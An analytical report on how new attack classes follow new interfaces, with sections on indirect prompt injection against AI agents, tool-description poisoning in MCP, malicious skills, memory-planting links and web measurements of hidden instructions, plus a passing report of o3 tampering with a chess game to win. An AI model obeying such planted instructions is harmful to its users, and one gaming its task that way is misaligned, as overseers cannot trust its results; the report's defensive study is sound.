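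In *A Holistic and Proactive Approach to Forecasting Cyber Threats* (2023), Almahmoud and colleagues tried to forecast attacks themselves, years ahead. They trained a model on monthly records of major cyber incidents in 36 countries over 11 years, combined with signals from research papers, news, blogs and tweets. They used it to project the trend of each of 42 known threats, and also placed each threat in one of five life-cycle phases.

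The extra signals could give earlier warning than a catalog, since researchers often discuss an attack before it becomes common. But they measure attention, which can be misleading. Clickjacking, for example, received much publicity in 2008, but criminals rarely used it.

Researchers usually test such a model by hiding the last part of the data and checking whether the model can predict it. This is a useful first check, but the people who choose the threats, keywords and sources already know what happened in the hidden years. A stronger test would compare the forecasts published in 2023 with incidents recorded since then, collected in the same way as the original data.

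The model would also have to beat a simple rule, such as assuming that each threat stays at last year's level or keeps growing at the same rate. Most trends continue most of the time, so a model can have a low average error and still miss every turning point. Defenders would benefit most from a correct forecast that a rare threat was about to become common or a common one was about to fade. A score for those cases alone would measure the model's usefulness to them much better than an average over all 42 threats.

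### Classes without a name

All of these methods extrapolate from a series of past observations, so they can't forecast an attack class until someone has named it and begun to count it. Almahmoud and colleagues could project only the 42 threats on their list. Forecasts based on CVE entries have the same problem, and the catalog's procedures make it worse.

MITRE explained that it named a new type of vulnerability only once reports were frequent enough for its staff to notice. The staff could then reclassify older entries, but they often found them by searching for keywords. These searches probably missed some entries, because early reports tend to describe a new type in varying words. The data are therefore least complete at the start of a series, which is the part that matters most for measuring a delay. Even a type with a name can be undercounted, as CSRF was in 2006.

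Until a type of vulnerability has a name, its examples are left unclassified. In 2006 MITRE listed 14.4 percent of entries as "other," because no available type fit, and another 11.2 percent as unknown, because the reports were too vague. A new class could have grown for years among these entries, which made up about a quarter of the catalog. MITRE's staff had some chance of spotting a new type because they informally reviewed the "other" entries when they updated their statistics, but reviewing all of them each time would have taken too much work.

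Prompt injection went through the same stages. The CWE catalog added an entry for it, CWE-1427, in November 2024, 26 months after Willison named it. Researchers already knew the attack well during that time, but a forecaster working from CWE assignments would have had no data on it to project.

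## Whether new attack classes follow adoption

Vulnerability catalogs begin counting an attack class late, so they can't show whether attacks follow the spread of an interface. Comparing the dates of individual cases is a more direct test. Researchers gain from being first, so they are likely to publish demonstrations soon after an interface appears. Criminals mostly want money, so they are likely to wait until enough people use the interface to make attacks profitable.

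### Dates from four platforms

The demonstration column includes a first public description if it explained how the attack works. A dash means that no reliable source gives the date or figure, though the event may still have happened.

| Interface and attack | Release | First public demonstration | First confirmed exploitation | Adoption figure near those dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser cookies, cross-site request forgery | September 1994 | May 2000 | — | — |
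| JavaScript, cross-site scripting | Late 1995 | — | Before February 2000 | — |
| Website databases, SQL injection | — | December 1998 | Mass attacks in 2008 | — |
| Web frames, clickjacking | — | 2002 | By 2010 | — |
| Amazon EC2, side channels | August 2006 | 2009 | — | — |
| Android, malicious apps | October 2008 | — | August 2010 | About 200,000 phones activated a day, August 2010 |
| Amazon's metadata credentials, server-side request forgery | June 2012 | — | March 2019 | — |
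| Cosmos DB notebooks, access to other customers' data | 2019 | August 2021 | — | — |
| ChatGPT plugins, indirect prompt injection | March 2023 | February 2023 | — | — |
| Claude's computer use, indirect prompt injection | October 22, 2024 | October 24, 2024 | — | — |
| MCP, malicious servers | November 25, 2024 | April 1, 2025 | September 2025 | More than 10,000 active public servers, December 2025 |
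| Comet, prompt injection across websites | July 2025 | August 2025 | — | — |
| Agent Skills, malicious skills | October 16, 2025 | — | Malicious listings by January 2026, victims not counted | 98,380 skills in two registries, January 2026 |

In the three cases on older platforms with both a release and a demonstration date, the demonstration came two to six years after the release. For agents, the delay ranged from two days for computer use to 127 days for MCP, and researchers described the attack on plugins a month before OpenAI announced them. Researchers did not wait for adoption before demonstrating these attacks. When Martin published his attack on computer use, the feature was new and failed most of the tasks in a standard test, so few people can have relied on it.

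There are fewer exploitation dates. Criminals took 22 months to reach Android, at most six years and nine months to steal cloud credentials, ten months to attack MCP users and three months to upload malicious skills. All of these attacks came after people had started using the interface, but that is almost unavoidable because criminals need users to steal from. It would be better evidence if attacks began at a similar level of adoption on each platform.

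The adoption figures don't allow that comparison. The Android figure comes from Eric Schmidt, then Google's chief executive, and counts new phones per day. The MCP figure counts servers, and the skills figure counts listings.

Only the MCP row has an entry in every column. In April 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack that hid instructions in a tool's description. In September, criminals used malicious server code instead. The September attack therefore shows that criminals attacked a new interface, but not that they adopted the researchers' method.

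### How many people use agent interfaces

MCP has the best adoption figures. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (December 2025) reports more than 10,000 active public servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the software kits for building with MCP. The download figure greatly overstates the number of people involved, because automated systems often download the same package each time they build a program. The server count measures how much developers offer, which may differ from how much people use.

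Actual use grew quickly in 2026. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), ChatGPT users' calls to MCP tools reached 98 times their January level by August and more than doubled in August alone. The foundation gives no absolute number, so the growth may have started from a small base. One request can cause several calls, so calls can grow faster than users. Railway, a hosting company, reported that its daily MCP users grew by more than 500 percent from July to August.

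The malicious email server appeared in September 2025, before most of this growth, so its author didn't wait for ChatGPT's users. MCP's early adopters included many software developers, whose computers often hold passwords to valuable systems, so a few thousand of them may attract criminals sooner than a million people who use an agent to plan holidays.

The figures for other interfaces are weaker. VPNCentral put the number of users of Claude's Chrome extension at more than three million, but no comparable count is available for Comet near the date of the first demonstration. One skill registry grew to more than 1.6 million skills, though that count includes skills nobody installed.

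### Prompt injection found on real websites

In 2025, Second Thoughts' *We're In the Windows 95 Era of AI Agent Security* reported no known attacks on agents outside researchers' tests, apart from some clumsy attempts to get AI reviewers to praise research papers. It also quoted a Google security manager who called real prompt injection attacks "exceedingly rare." Several groups have since looked for such attacks systematically.

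In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) searched 1.2 billion web pages for 3,963 suspicious phrases. The pages made up about half of the October 2025 snapshot of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They added matches from two services that scan the internet for connected computers, and reviewed the matches to exclude articles that only discussed prompt injection. They confirmed 15,387 instructions to AI systems on 11,722 pages. In the Common Crawl data, about eight pages in a million contained one.

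Many of these instructions were not attacks in the usual sense. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to detect automated visitors, and 1,500 to improve someone's reputation. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, told the model to return random numbers. About 70 percent of the instructions were in parts of the page that browsers don't display.

Khodayari and colleagues also tested the instructions on 13 models in 5,200 trials. Smaller models reading plain text followed them up to 8 percent of the time. When the researchers kept the page's structure, which gives a model clues about where text comes from, the rate fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 percent.

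In April 2026, Google published a similar search of Common Crawl. It found pranks, attempts to get AI assistants to recommend a business, and a small number of attempts to steal data or delete files. Most of the malicious ones looked like experiments by individual website owners, who had not copied the advanced methods that researchers published in 2025. The malicious category grew by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no count, so we don't know how many pages that represents.

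In December 2025, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported finding a scam page for military glasses in its own monitoring data. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to make an AI ad reviewer approve it. Unit 42 called this the first such case it had observed and knew of no confirmed success against a working ad reviewer. Across its data, the most common aim was to make a model produce irrelevant output (28.6 percent), followed by destroying data (14.2 percent).

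Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026) reports the largest increase. Detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1 percent of the prompts Check Point observed. Check Point inferred that many of these were probably indirect injections, because agents receive long prompts when they read web pages and documents, but it did not identify them as such. Its chart shows separate detection rates for short and long prompts, so the 1 percent may be a share of long prompts only.

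| Source | What it could see | Increase | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | Half of one Common Crawl snapshot, plus matches from two scanning services | None, a single count | Email, private documents, pages behind logins, unusual wording |
| Google | Several Common Crawl snapshots | 32 percent in three months | The same, including most social media |
| Unit 42 | Web pages in its monitoring data | None reported | Whether any AI system obeyed |
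| Check Point Research | Prompts in its monitoring data | About fivefold in two months | Where the text in a long prompt came from |

None of these sources would have recorded the supplier's email to Ana as an email attack, because two searched public web pages, one monitored web pages, and one recorded only that a prompt was long. Google and Khodayari and colleagues searched the same archive, so their results partly confirm each other's reading of it but are not independent evidence about the web. Unit 42 and Check Point sell protection against these attacks, which gives them a reason to emphasize increases.

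All four sources mainly measured attempts. Attacks on coding agents provide better evidence of actual effects. Check Point found that a settings file in a software project could run an attacker's command as soon as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, opened the project. Anthropic fixed the flaw. Months later, a worm (malware that copies itself from one computer to another) installed itself inside Claude Code and similar tools. A copycat campaign then hit more than 5,500 code repositories in one afternoon.

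Ordinary businesses have also exploited agents' memory. Check Point cites a Microsoft report of 50 cases in which 31 companies hid instructions in "Summarize with AI" links. The companies wanted better recommendations, so a click on one of these links instructed the user's assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. Rehberger had shown about two years earlier that attackers could plant false memories in ChatGPT.

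### Why criminals may wait

Second Thoughts attributed the lack of attacks in 2025 to the small profit available. Personal computers went on sale in the late 1970s, and viruses became a serious problem only 10 to 15 years later. Two economic models make this reasoning more precise.

Adam O'Donnell's *When Malware Attacks (Anything but Windows)* (2008) asked when criminals would turn from Windows to the much less common Mac. In simplified form, his model compares how many victims an attacker could reach on each. Let f be the Mac's share of all computers, and p the share of attacks that antivirus software stops on Windows. If Macs have no antivirus software, an attacker reaches more victims on Macs when

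f > (1 − f) × (1 − p)

Solving for f gives

f > (1 − p) / (2 − p)

If antivirus software stops 80 percent of attacks on Windows, Macs become the better target once they make up about 17 percent of all computers. If it stops 95 percent, the threshold is only about 5 percent. A small platform can become attractive to attackers without gaining any users, because defenders improve protection on the large one.

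This also makes the model hard to test. In 2012, when well under a sixth of the world's computers were Macs, malware called Flashback infected more than 600,000 of them. A supporter of the model could say that antivirus software on Windows must have been more than 80 percent effective, while a critic could say that the attackers had never made the calculation.

O'Donnell's comparison also assumes that attacks cost the same on both platforms and that each victim is worth the same. These assumptions fit agents poorly. Ana still has her own inbox and browser, so a criminal who wants her money can send her an ordinary phishing email instead of attacking her agent. The criminal's choice depends on which method works better on the same person.

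In *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, Luca Allodi, Fabio Massacci and Julian Williams model an attacker who must do a lot of work to develop a new attack but little to reuse it. The attacker therefore delays developing another while the old one still works on enough victims. The model predicts that criminals who attack large numbers of people will usually exploit only one vulnerability per version of a program, prefer vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit, and be slow to use new ones. The researchers found support for all three predictions in a dataset of about two million attack signatures.

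Several cases fit this model. Criminals largely ignored clickjacking while SQL injection still worked, and most of those who uploaded malicious skills used ordinary malware instead of prompt injection. Check Point similarly found that weak logins and known bugs in exposed AI servers, both conventional targets, were among the most actively exploited weaknesses.

The instructions on public websites fit the model less well, because a site owner can write one in a minute for free. Attempts that are this easy to make should appear early and come from all kinds of people, and Khodayari and colleagues found that they did. It costs more to develop an attack that works reliably and makes money. Google argued that criminals had found prompt injection too difficult, and that hijacked AI systems often couldn't carry out the malicious action. It expected attacks to grow in number and sophistication, because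 agents are becoming more capable and criminals can use AI to lower their costs.

Exploitation therefore seems to depend on how profitable an attack is compared with older methods, and adoption is only one factor in that profit. A forecast based on adoption alone would have predicted far more clickjacking than occurred, and would have predicted malicious MCP servers later than they appeared.

### Attention to security in research papers

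If researchers respond to novelty, their papers should show it. In *Measuring security development in information technologies*, Percia David, Maréchal and colleagues (2023) studied 340,569 papers from 1991 to 2020 on arXiv, an online archive. The papers covered 20 areas of computer science, including databases, robotics and operating systems.

Percia David and colleagues measured an area's growth by its share of all papers posted each month, and its attention to security by the share of its papers with words such as "security," "privacy" or "reliability" in the title or abstract. Attention to security rose over time in all 20 areas, and the team concluded that researchers take up security late in a technology's development. But they found no significant relationship between an area's growth and its attention to security.

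The second result counts against a simple rule that security research follows growth. Neither result is strong evidence about attacks, because the study measured only what scientists wrote. The keywords are also so broad that a paper about a reliable robot arm would count as attention to security, and about 30 percent of all papers on artificial intelligence were counted this way. Percia David and colleagues acknowledged that a general rise in concern about cybersecurity could explain the upward trend, and they left the length of the delay to future research.

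Agents seem to be an exception to the pattern in which attacks get attention late. Greshake and colleagues described indirect prompt injection before OpenAI announced plugins, and by 2026 reviewers could draw on dozens of papers about attacks on agents.

### Why the delays became shorter

The delay before new attack classes were demonstrated fell from years on older platforms to days or months for agents. At least four factors besides the interfaces could explain the drop.

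Martin could reuse a known attack, but the Zope developers could not. Knowing about a type of attack doesn't always make it quick to apply to a new system, though. Researchers knew about side channels before Amazon opened EC2, but still took three years to demonstrate them there.

A protocol can be slow to require a defense against a known attack. In a mix-up attack, a program that uses several login services confuses one with another and may send secrets to the wrong one. Internet engineers published a standard check against this attack in 2022, but MCP made the check mandatory only in its July 2026 revision, 20 months after the protocol's release (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*).

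More people were looking for malicious skills than for early Android malware, which makes the first recorded attack earlier even if attackers behave the same way. Old web archives could help check this. Google compared several snapshots, and running the same search on snapshots from 2023 would show when hidden instructions first appeared, regardless of when researchers became interested.

**Faster disclosure** could account for some of the shorter delays, because the dates in the table are mostly publication dates. Zeller and Felten waited a year after notifying the New York Times of a flaw, while Tenet Security published its attack on coding agents six days after notifying Sentry. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) describes a flaw in the automated software pipeline of Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, that Google patched within four days. Differences of this size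 could explain why one delay is several months shorter than another, but they can't explain a fall from more than five years to two days.

Researchers now use AI systems to find flaws in widely used software. The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026) reports that security researchers found two critical flaws in the programming language PHP during audits that used OpenAI and Google models. An estimated 70 percent of websites use PHP. Its developers released fixes on October 21, 2026.

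News of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that criminals using AI would attack before website owners could update. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026). By October 26, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

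The PHP case shows that AI can help researchers find serious flaws in old, widely used software. It doesn't show AI finding a new attack class, and PHP was not a new interface. AI-assisted discovery also can't explain why the first demonstrated attack on computer use came so quickly in 2024, since that attack required hidden text rather than a search through code.

The case also doesn't settle whether AI makes criminals faster. The language was widely used and AI tools were capable, which should have encouraged a rapid mass attack. None had been reported by October 26, which fits the model of attackers who are slow to change methods. But that was only five days after the fixes, and some large sites had taken unusual precautions.

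Knowledge carried over from earlier attacks seems the best explanation for the short delays before attacks on agents were demonstrated, because nearly all of these cases are old attack classes applied to new interfaces. A larger number of researchers may be just as important in explaining the delays before exploitation, and the available dates aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

### The cases that are missing

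The table contains only interfaces that people attacked or that researchers showed how to attack. A table of interfaces chosen by popularity would include more with no known attacks.

RSS feeds became widespread without a notable attack class of their own. News sites and blogs adopted them widely in the 2000s so that readers could follow many sites in one program. Researchers showed in 2006 that a malicious feed could run scripts in some of these programs, but this was cross-site scripting, an existing attack class, delivered through a feed.

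Voice assistants are a less clear case. In 2017, researchers at Zhejiang University used ultrasound, which people can't hear, to give commands to popular assistants. The attack was new and the assistants were in many millions of homes, but few criminals are known to have used it. An attacker usually has to get a speaker close to each victim, which is much more work than sending an email.

The table's 13 rows also cover only four platforms, and these are not independent. Phones and cloud services use web technology, and browser agents inherit the web's cookies, logins and scripts. Some of the same people and companies built several of the platforms. A curve fitted to these dates would look precise but depend mostly on which cases someone chose to include.

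Cases whose outcomes aren't yet known make the problem worse. Computer use has been available for just over two years without a documented criminal campaign in this record. The first Android malware took almost that long to appear, and the first confirmed theft through Amazon's metadata service took more than three times as long. The lack of a campaign could mean that the attack isn't profitable, or only that not enough time has passed.

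### How many attacks on agents are native to agents

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 274 papers, 86 of them on threats to agents. It divided the threats into three groups by whether a language model on its own would face the same problem. An inherited threat affects the model in the same way without the agent software. An amplified threat also exists in the model alone, but becomes more effective once the model has tools and works in several steps. An agent-native threat has no counterpart in a standalone model.

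They found that 50.5 percent of the attacks were native to agents, 41.4 percent were inherited or amplified, and 8.1 percent were hard to classify. Most jailbreaks, which persuade a model to ignore its safety rules, were inherited or amplified. In one study they cite, a GPT-4o browser agent carried out harmful requests 74 percent of the time, compared with 12 percent for the same model in a chat.

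Shahriar and colleagues compared agents only with standalone models, not with websites, phones or older software, so the first figure doesn't show that half of attacks on agents are new. The threats they class as native to agents include poisoned memory, which resembles stored cross-site scripting, and malicious MCP tools, which resemble malicious software packages. By their test, Hardy's confused deputy from 1988 would also count as native to agents, because a model without permissions has no authority to misuse.

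The share of attacks counted as native depends heavily on how prompt injection is classified. Shahriar and colleagues counted 23 of 36 injection attacks as native, reasoning that a standalone model never reads the outputs of untrusted tools. Their percentages are consistent with a total of 99 or 111 classified attacks. Counting all 23 as inherited, because they have the same cause as direct prompt injection, would lower the native share from about half to between 27 and 30 percent.

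The native group also includes cases with no outside attacker. In one, OpenAI's o3 model was told to win against a strong chess program and usually did so by tampering with the game. This failure is serious, but it isn't a class of attack that criminals could bring to a new interface.

The survey's percentages describe what researchers chose to study. Of the 74 papers with a clear entry point, 56.8 percent attacked through the user's query or the developer's instructions. Shahriar and colleagues attributed this partly to convenience, since such tests need no tools or memory. Only five papers attacked messages between agents. None attacked the step in which an agent reviews its own work, so the survey can't show whether that step is safe or whether researchers haven't tried to attack it.

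## How earlier warnings about new interfaces turned out

Researchers, designers and government agencies have often warned about attacks on new interfaces, and some of their warnings are now old enough to judge. A warning helps a designer most if it comes before anyone has publicly demonstrated the attack and is specific enough that later events could prove it wrong. Judging a warning also means checking both whether the attack class appeared and whether the warning changed the design, because a designer who acts on a warning may prevent the attack and make the warning look like a false alarm.

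### MITRE on CSRF, 2007

MITRE added a warning about CSRF to the final version of its 2007 report on the CVE catalog. MITRE expected reports of the flaw to increase significantly "if (and when)" more researchers began to look for it. Grossman had called CSRF a "sleeping giant," and it was hard to detect automatically.

The Zope developers had demonstrated CSRF about seven years before MITRE's forecast, so MITRE was predicting more reports of a known class of attack. CSRF's share of the catalog did rise, to about 4.5 percent in the 2025 data. But MITRE gave no date or size for the increase and said it depended on researchers' interest, so it could have attributed another decade of few reports to a lack of research.

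The forecast relied on how often paid testers found the flaw, and that reasoning was better than the forecast's wording. But the warning had little visible effect on design at first, since Zeller and Felten were still asking for built-in protection in 2008.

### Felt and colleagues on websites, 2011

In 2011, browser makers were beginning to let websites use a visitor's location, camera and other device features. Felt and colleagues had shown that Android apps could use each other's permissions, and they warned that the same attacks "will be a concern for future web applications." They wanted browser makers to deal with the problem before device access became common.

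Felt and colleagues' main example was a video site that a user has permanently allowed to record and stream, and that starts recording as soon as it loads. If a malicious page loads the site in an invisible frame, the camera starts streaming without the user's knowledge. In a second route they described, the malicious page sends a message to a site that performs services for other sites.

The warning was specific, and browser makers had already acted on part of it. Firefox, Safari and Chrome asked users before a framed site could use their location, even if they had already approved that site. Felt and colleagues pointed out that this extra prompt didn't protect separate windows or two frames on the same page. They wanted similar protection for every device permission.

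Browser makers later extended the restriction on frames. A framed page from another site can now use the camera, microphone or location only if the surrounding page has access itself and passes it on. This blocks the hidden-frame attack unless the user has also given the malicious page access. Borrowing permissions between websites never became a major form of web crime, either because the danger was small or because the restriction worked. We can't tell which from the lack of attacks. It's also unclear how much the 2011 warning contributed, because browser makers had started restricting frames before it.

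### Greshake and colleagues on applications that read outside content, 2023

*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) listed six threats to applications that pass retrieved content to a language model. The team built a mock assistant with web search, email, an address book and a memory before Microsoft launched Bing Chat or OpenAI announced plugins. They thought of it as a possible future product, and later found that it closely resembled the real products.

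The paper contained both the warning and the demonstrations, so the warning did not come before the first attack, but it did come before most of the products. The paper first appeared in February 2023, but its full text includes tests of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March, so parts of the list may have been added some weeks later.

| Threat | Example from 2023 | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
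| Information gathering | An assistant reads a hostile email and sends out private data | Demonstrations against ChatGPT's connectors and Claude's browser extension; a few attempts on public web pages |
| Fraud | A chatbot directs users to a phishing site | Demonstration on Bing Chat; a scam page that tried to fool an AI ad reviewer |
| Intrusion | An instruction stays in memory and acts in later sessions | 31 companies tried to plant instructions in assistants' memory |
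| Malware | A prompt spreads itself from one email assistant to another | Radware's demonstration of an attack that could spread between victims |
| Manipulated content | A chatbot gives biased answers or undisclosed advertising | About 1,500 instructions on public web pages meant to improve someone's reputation |
| Availability | A chatbot becomes slow or useless | 3,504 copies of an instruction to return random numbers |

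By this record, the list did well, since every threat on it has at least been demonstrated and people outside research have attempted most of them. But Greshake and colleagues did not rank the threats, and a reader in 2023 would probably have worried most about stolen data and self-spreading prompts. The most common attempts on public websites have been much less dramatic, such as promoting a business or making a model produce nonsense.

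The list was also very broad. Greshake and colleagues wrote that one could conceivably map "all known cybersecurity threats" to these applications, and a forecast that broad can't miss a known threat. Their individual tests are more informative. One showed that an assistant could reinfect itself by reading its own notes.

In another test, in 2023, Greshake and colleagues found that an instruction hidden in a software package could influence the code that GitHub Copilot suggested, but it worked much less well inside larger programs. They said more research was needed to know whether the attack was practical. Three years later, Tenet's fake error reports succeeded 85 percent of the time against coding agents. The two attacks aren't the same, and much of the difference comes from what the products can do. Copilot in 2023 suggested code to a programmer, whereas the newer agents fetch reports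 and run commands themselves.

AI companies responded with safeguards but did not remove the cause. OpenAI's plugins, announced a month after the paper, still put outsiders' text in the same context as the user's request.

### The MCP specification on tool descriptions, 2024 to 2026

The first version of MCP's specification is dated November 5, 2024. Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2024) warned that tools "represent arbitrary code execution" and required applications to get the user's explicit consent before running one. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2024), from the same version, advised developers to keep a person in the loop and to check a tool's results before passing them to the model. Neither page warned that a tool's description could be malicious. The protocol also included a message for announcing that a server's tools had changed, but *Tools* did not require applications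 to ask for the user's approval again.

The warning about descriptions first appeared in the March 26, 2025 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP). That revision added annotations, which are labels a server uses to state, for example, that a tool only reads data (Model Context Protocol, 2025). The revised page on tools required applications to treat annotations as untrusted unless they came from a trusted server. A copy of the revised overview kept by Glama (2025), a directory of MCP servers, applies this more broadly to "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations."

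Invariant Labs published its attack through tool descriptions six days later. The revision seems to address a different danger, so its date alone doesn't show that it forecast the attack. In a history of the rule, the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers recalled that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, had asked how an application could use a label it couldn't trust. Another reviewer wanted applications to ignore labels from untrusted servers. They compromised by calling the labels hints and letting each application decide how much weight to give them.

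The rule that applications must distrust every tool label was meant to guard against false labels, such as a tool marked read-only that deletes files, rather than hidden instructions. An application can follow the rule and still give the model a tool description that contains hidden instructions.

Asking for consent when a tool runs, as the specification did, didn't solve the problem either. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (April 21, 2025) explained that a malicious server can influence the model before the user has agreed to run any of its tools, because the model reads the tools' descriptions earlier.

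Someone could have foreseen this from ChatGPT's plugins, which had the same weakness. Greshake and colleagues also missed it. The first prompt of their imitation assistant described its tools, but the researchers had written those descriptions themselves. Their list of ways attackers could deliver instructions included web pages, emails, copied text and images, but not tool descriptions.

The specification's guidance on descriptions and annotations changed little after the attack became public. The July 2026 revision made nine major changes, including the removal of sessions, but the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog lists no change to how applications should treat descriptions. The rule on annotations has the same wording as before. As of March 2026, the maintainers knew of no application that showed annotations to users in approval prompts, and most applications treated a user's decision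 to install a server as sufficient proof that it could be trusted.

The maintainers had a reasonable argument for leaving the protocol unchanged, since a label can't stop a malicious server. They recommended restricting network access or running tools in an isolated environment instead. Five proposals for new labels were also open, including one by GitHub and OpenAI to mark untrusted and sensitive data.

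### Anthropic on computer use, October 2024

On the day Anthropic released computer use, its documentation warned in a large red "Caution" box that Claude would in some circumstances follow commands in web pages or images even if they conflicted with the user's instructions (quoted in Willison, 2024, *Initial explorations of Anthropic’s new Computer Use capability*). Anthropic advised developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data and actions.

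Martin's demonstration came two days later. On October 25, Willison reported another, by Johann Rehberger, in which a web page got Claude to download and run a program that put the computer under an outsider's control. Willison noted that Anthropic had warned of exactly this.

Anthropic's warning was specific, correct and made before both demonstrations. It was also much easier to make than the others, because Anthropic could test the product before release. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), the company said it had built its own sets of prompt injection attacks and trained the model on them. Its warning was therefore closer to reporting a known defect than to making a forecast.

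Besides warning of the risks, Anthropic provided sample software that ran the agent in a container, which separates it from the rest of the developer's computer. It also recommended limiting internet access to the sites a task required and having a person oversee sensitive steps. But it left these precautions to developers, and it still labeled the feature a beta in the documentation for its 2025 models.

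Anthropic said it was better to introduce computer use while its models still needed only the second level of safeguards on its own scale, so that it could work on safety problems "before the stakes are too high." This is a defensible reason to release a product with a known flaw, as long as few people give it access to anything valuable. No documented criminal campaign followed in the first two years, which fits Anthropic's reasoning, although the early product's poor performance may have protected users just as much.

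### Surveys of emerging technology

Government-funded surveys cover far more technologies, so they should provide the misses and false alarms that a list of well-known warnings leaves out. One example is *2016 Emerging Technology Domains Risk Survey* (King, Klinedinst and colleagues, 2016), which the CERT Coordination Center wrote for the US Department of Homeland Security. It named ten technologies expected to mature over the following five years, including smart medical devices, according to Health Data Management's *CERT report identifies 10 at-risk emerging technologies*.

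Those five years ended in 2021, but the forecast is still hard to score. In May 2017, the WannaCry ransomware infected hospital scanners and other diagnostic equipment. That could count as a hit for medical devices, although WannaCry used an ordinary Windows flaw and also infected office computers. A forecast that names a risky technology but no attack class will fit almost any later incident.

The next edition, *2017 Emerging Technology Domains Risk Survey* (Klinedinst, Land and O'Meara, 2017), came out just as interest in machine learning was growing. Klinedinst said that machine learning and robotics "may have as-yet-undiscovered risks," as quoted in ZDNet's *CERT : These emerging technologies bring new risks*. No later event could have proved this false. It was fair advice about where to look for risks, but designers could not learn from it what to change.

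ENISA's *Foresight Cybersecurity Threats for 2030* (2024) updates a ranking of threats that the European Union's cybersecurity agency first published in 2022. The original took eight months, according to SoS-VO's *Supply Chain Compromise and Disinformation Rank High*, and ENISA developed its method with futurists, sociologists and forecasters. Compromise of software dependencies ranked first. Attackers had already done something very similar in 2020, when they hid malicious code in updates to SolarWinds' network software, so ENISA was predicting that an existing problem would continue.

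ENISA's ranking changed considerably in two years. Disinformation fell from second place to below sixth, and ENISA's *Skills shortage and unpatched systems soar to high-ranking 2030 cyber threats* lists attacks on unpatched and outdated systems as a new entry in fourth place. The 2022 top ten had therefore left out a threat that ENISA later judged important and that was already familiar, since WannaCry had spread through unpatched computers in 2017. The 2022 list ranked abuse of artificial intelligence tenth, but that category is so broad that nearly any attack on an agent could be counted as a correct prediction.

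It is too early to score the forecast for 2030. Even in 2030, a judge would have to decide what it means for a threat to have "emerged." These surveys may help a government decide what to study, but they are poor evidence of whether anyone can predict attack classes.

Clickjacking is a clearer false alarm, since criminals made little use of it despite the publicity in 2008.

### Google on WebMCP, June 2026

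On June 9, 2026, the day the public trial of WebMCP began, Google published security advice for developers of agents that call tools on web pages. It warned that a website could attack an agent by hiding instructions in the names, parameters or descriptions of its tools, and that a legitimate website's tool could return malicious text from someone else, such as a user comment.

Huang, a Microsoft engineer, had presented both routes seven months earlier in *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (2025). He noted that people working with MCP already called the first one "tool poisoning". He also assumed that agents could inherit the user's identity from the browser, know the user's payment details and combine information from several sites.

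In its guidance, Google told developers to limit how much text an agent accepts, restrict the agent to sites relevant to the task, and ask the user to confirm actions. Google also said that nobody can guarantee safety inside the model.

Google warned that websites may be malicious, but then contradicted this by telling agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or read-only label clearly says otherwise. The website writes both the description and the label, so a hostile site could mark a tool that makes a purchase as read-only, and an agent following Google's advice might use it without asking the user. Under MCP's stricter rule, applications should not trust such labels from unknown servers, and most sites on the open web are unknown.

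On September 1, Google added a label for consequential actions, such as booking travel or transferring money, to its separate guidance for websites. The June version had labels only for untrusted content and read-only tools. The new label should help honest sites get the user's confirmation, but a dishonest site can leave it out.

A demonstration of prompt injection against an agent that uses WebMCP would be weak evidence that this warning was right, because prompt injection already works on other interfaces. Attacks on real users would be more informative, as would a record of which of the two routes those attacks took. Attackers don't have to wait for a browser's built-in agent, because several browser extensions already let agents find and call WebMCP tools, according to Chromium's notice of the trial, *Intent to Experiment*.

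Google's claims about defenses are easier to prove wrong. For high-risk content, it recommended converting a tool's output to Base64, a way of writing data with a small set of characters, before giving it to the model. This makes the text about a third longer but prevents an attacker from faking the marker that ends the untrusted text. The model still has to decode the text and avoid following any instructions in it. If researchers find that encoded attacks succeed nearly as often as plain ones, Google's rating was too optimistic.

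Google can still act on such results while WebMCP remains in trial.

### Foresight or remembered hits

| Warning | Before a public demonstration? | Could events prove it wrong? | Did the attacks appear? | Did the design change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MITRE on CSRF, 2007 | No, about seven years after | Only in part | Yes, reports rose | Not visibly by 2008 |
| Felt and colleagues on websites, 2011 | Apparently, for websites | Yes | Not as a major crime | Yes, for frames |
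| Greshake and colleagues, 2023 | No, published together | Only in part | Yes, most at least attempted | Safeguards added, cause unchanged |
| MCP on untrusted labels, March 2025 | Yes, by six days | Only in part | Yes, but in a form the rule didn't address | Very little |
| Anthropic on computer use, 2024 | Yes, by two days | Yes | Yes, in demonstrations | Training and isolation, cause unchanged |
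| CERT survey, 2016 | Unclear, no class named | No | Depends on the judge | Unknown |
| ENISA for 2030, 2022 | No, for its top threat | Hardly | Due in 2030 | Unknown |

Only two of the seven warnings, those by Felt and colleagues and by Anthropic, were specific and came before a demonstration. Both applied a known cause to a new interface. None of the seven predicted a cause that nobody had described before.

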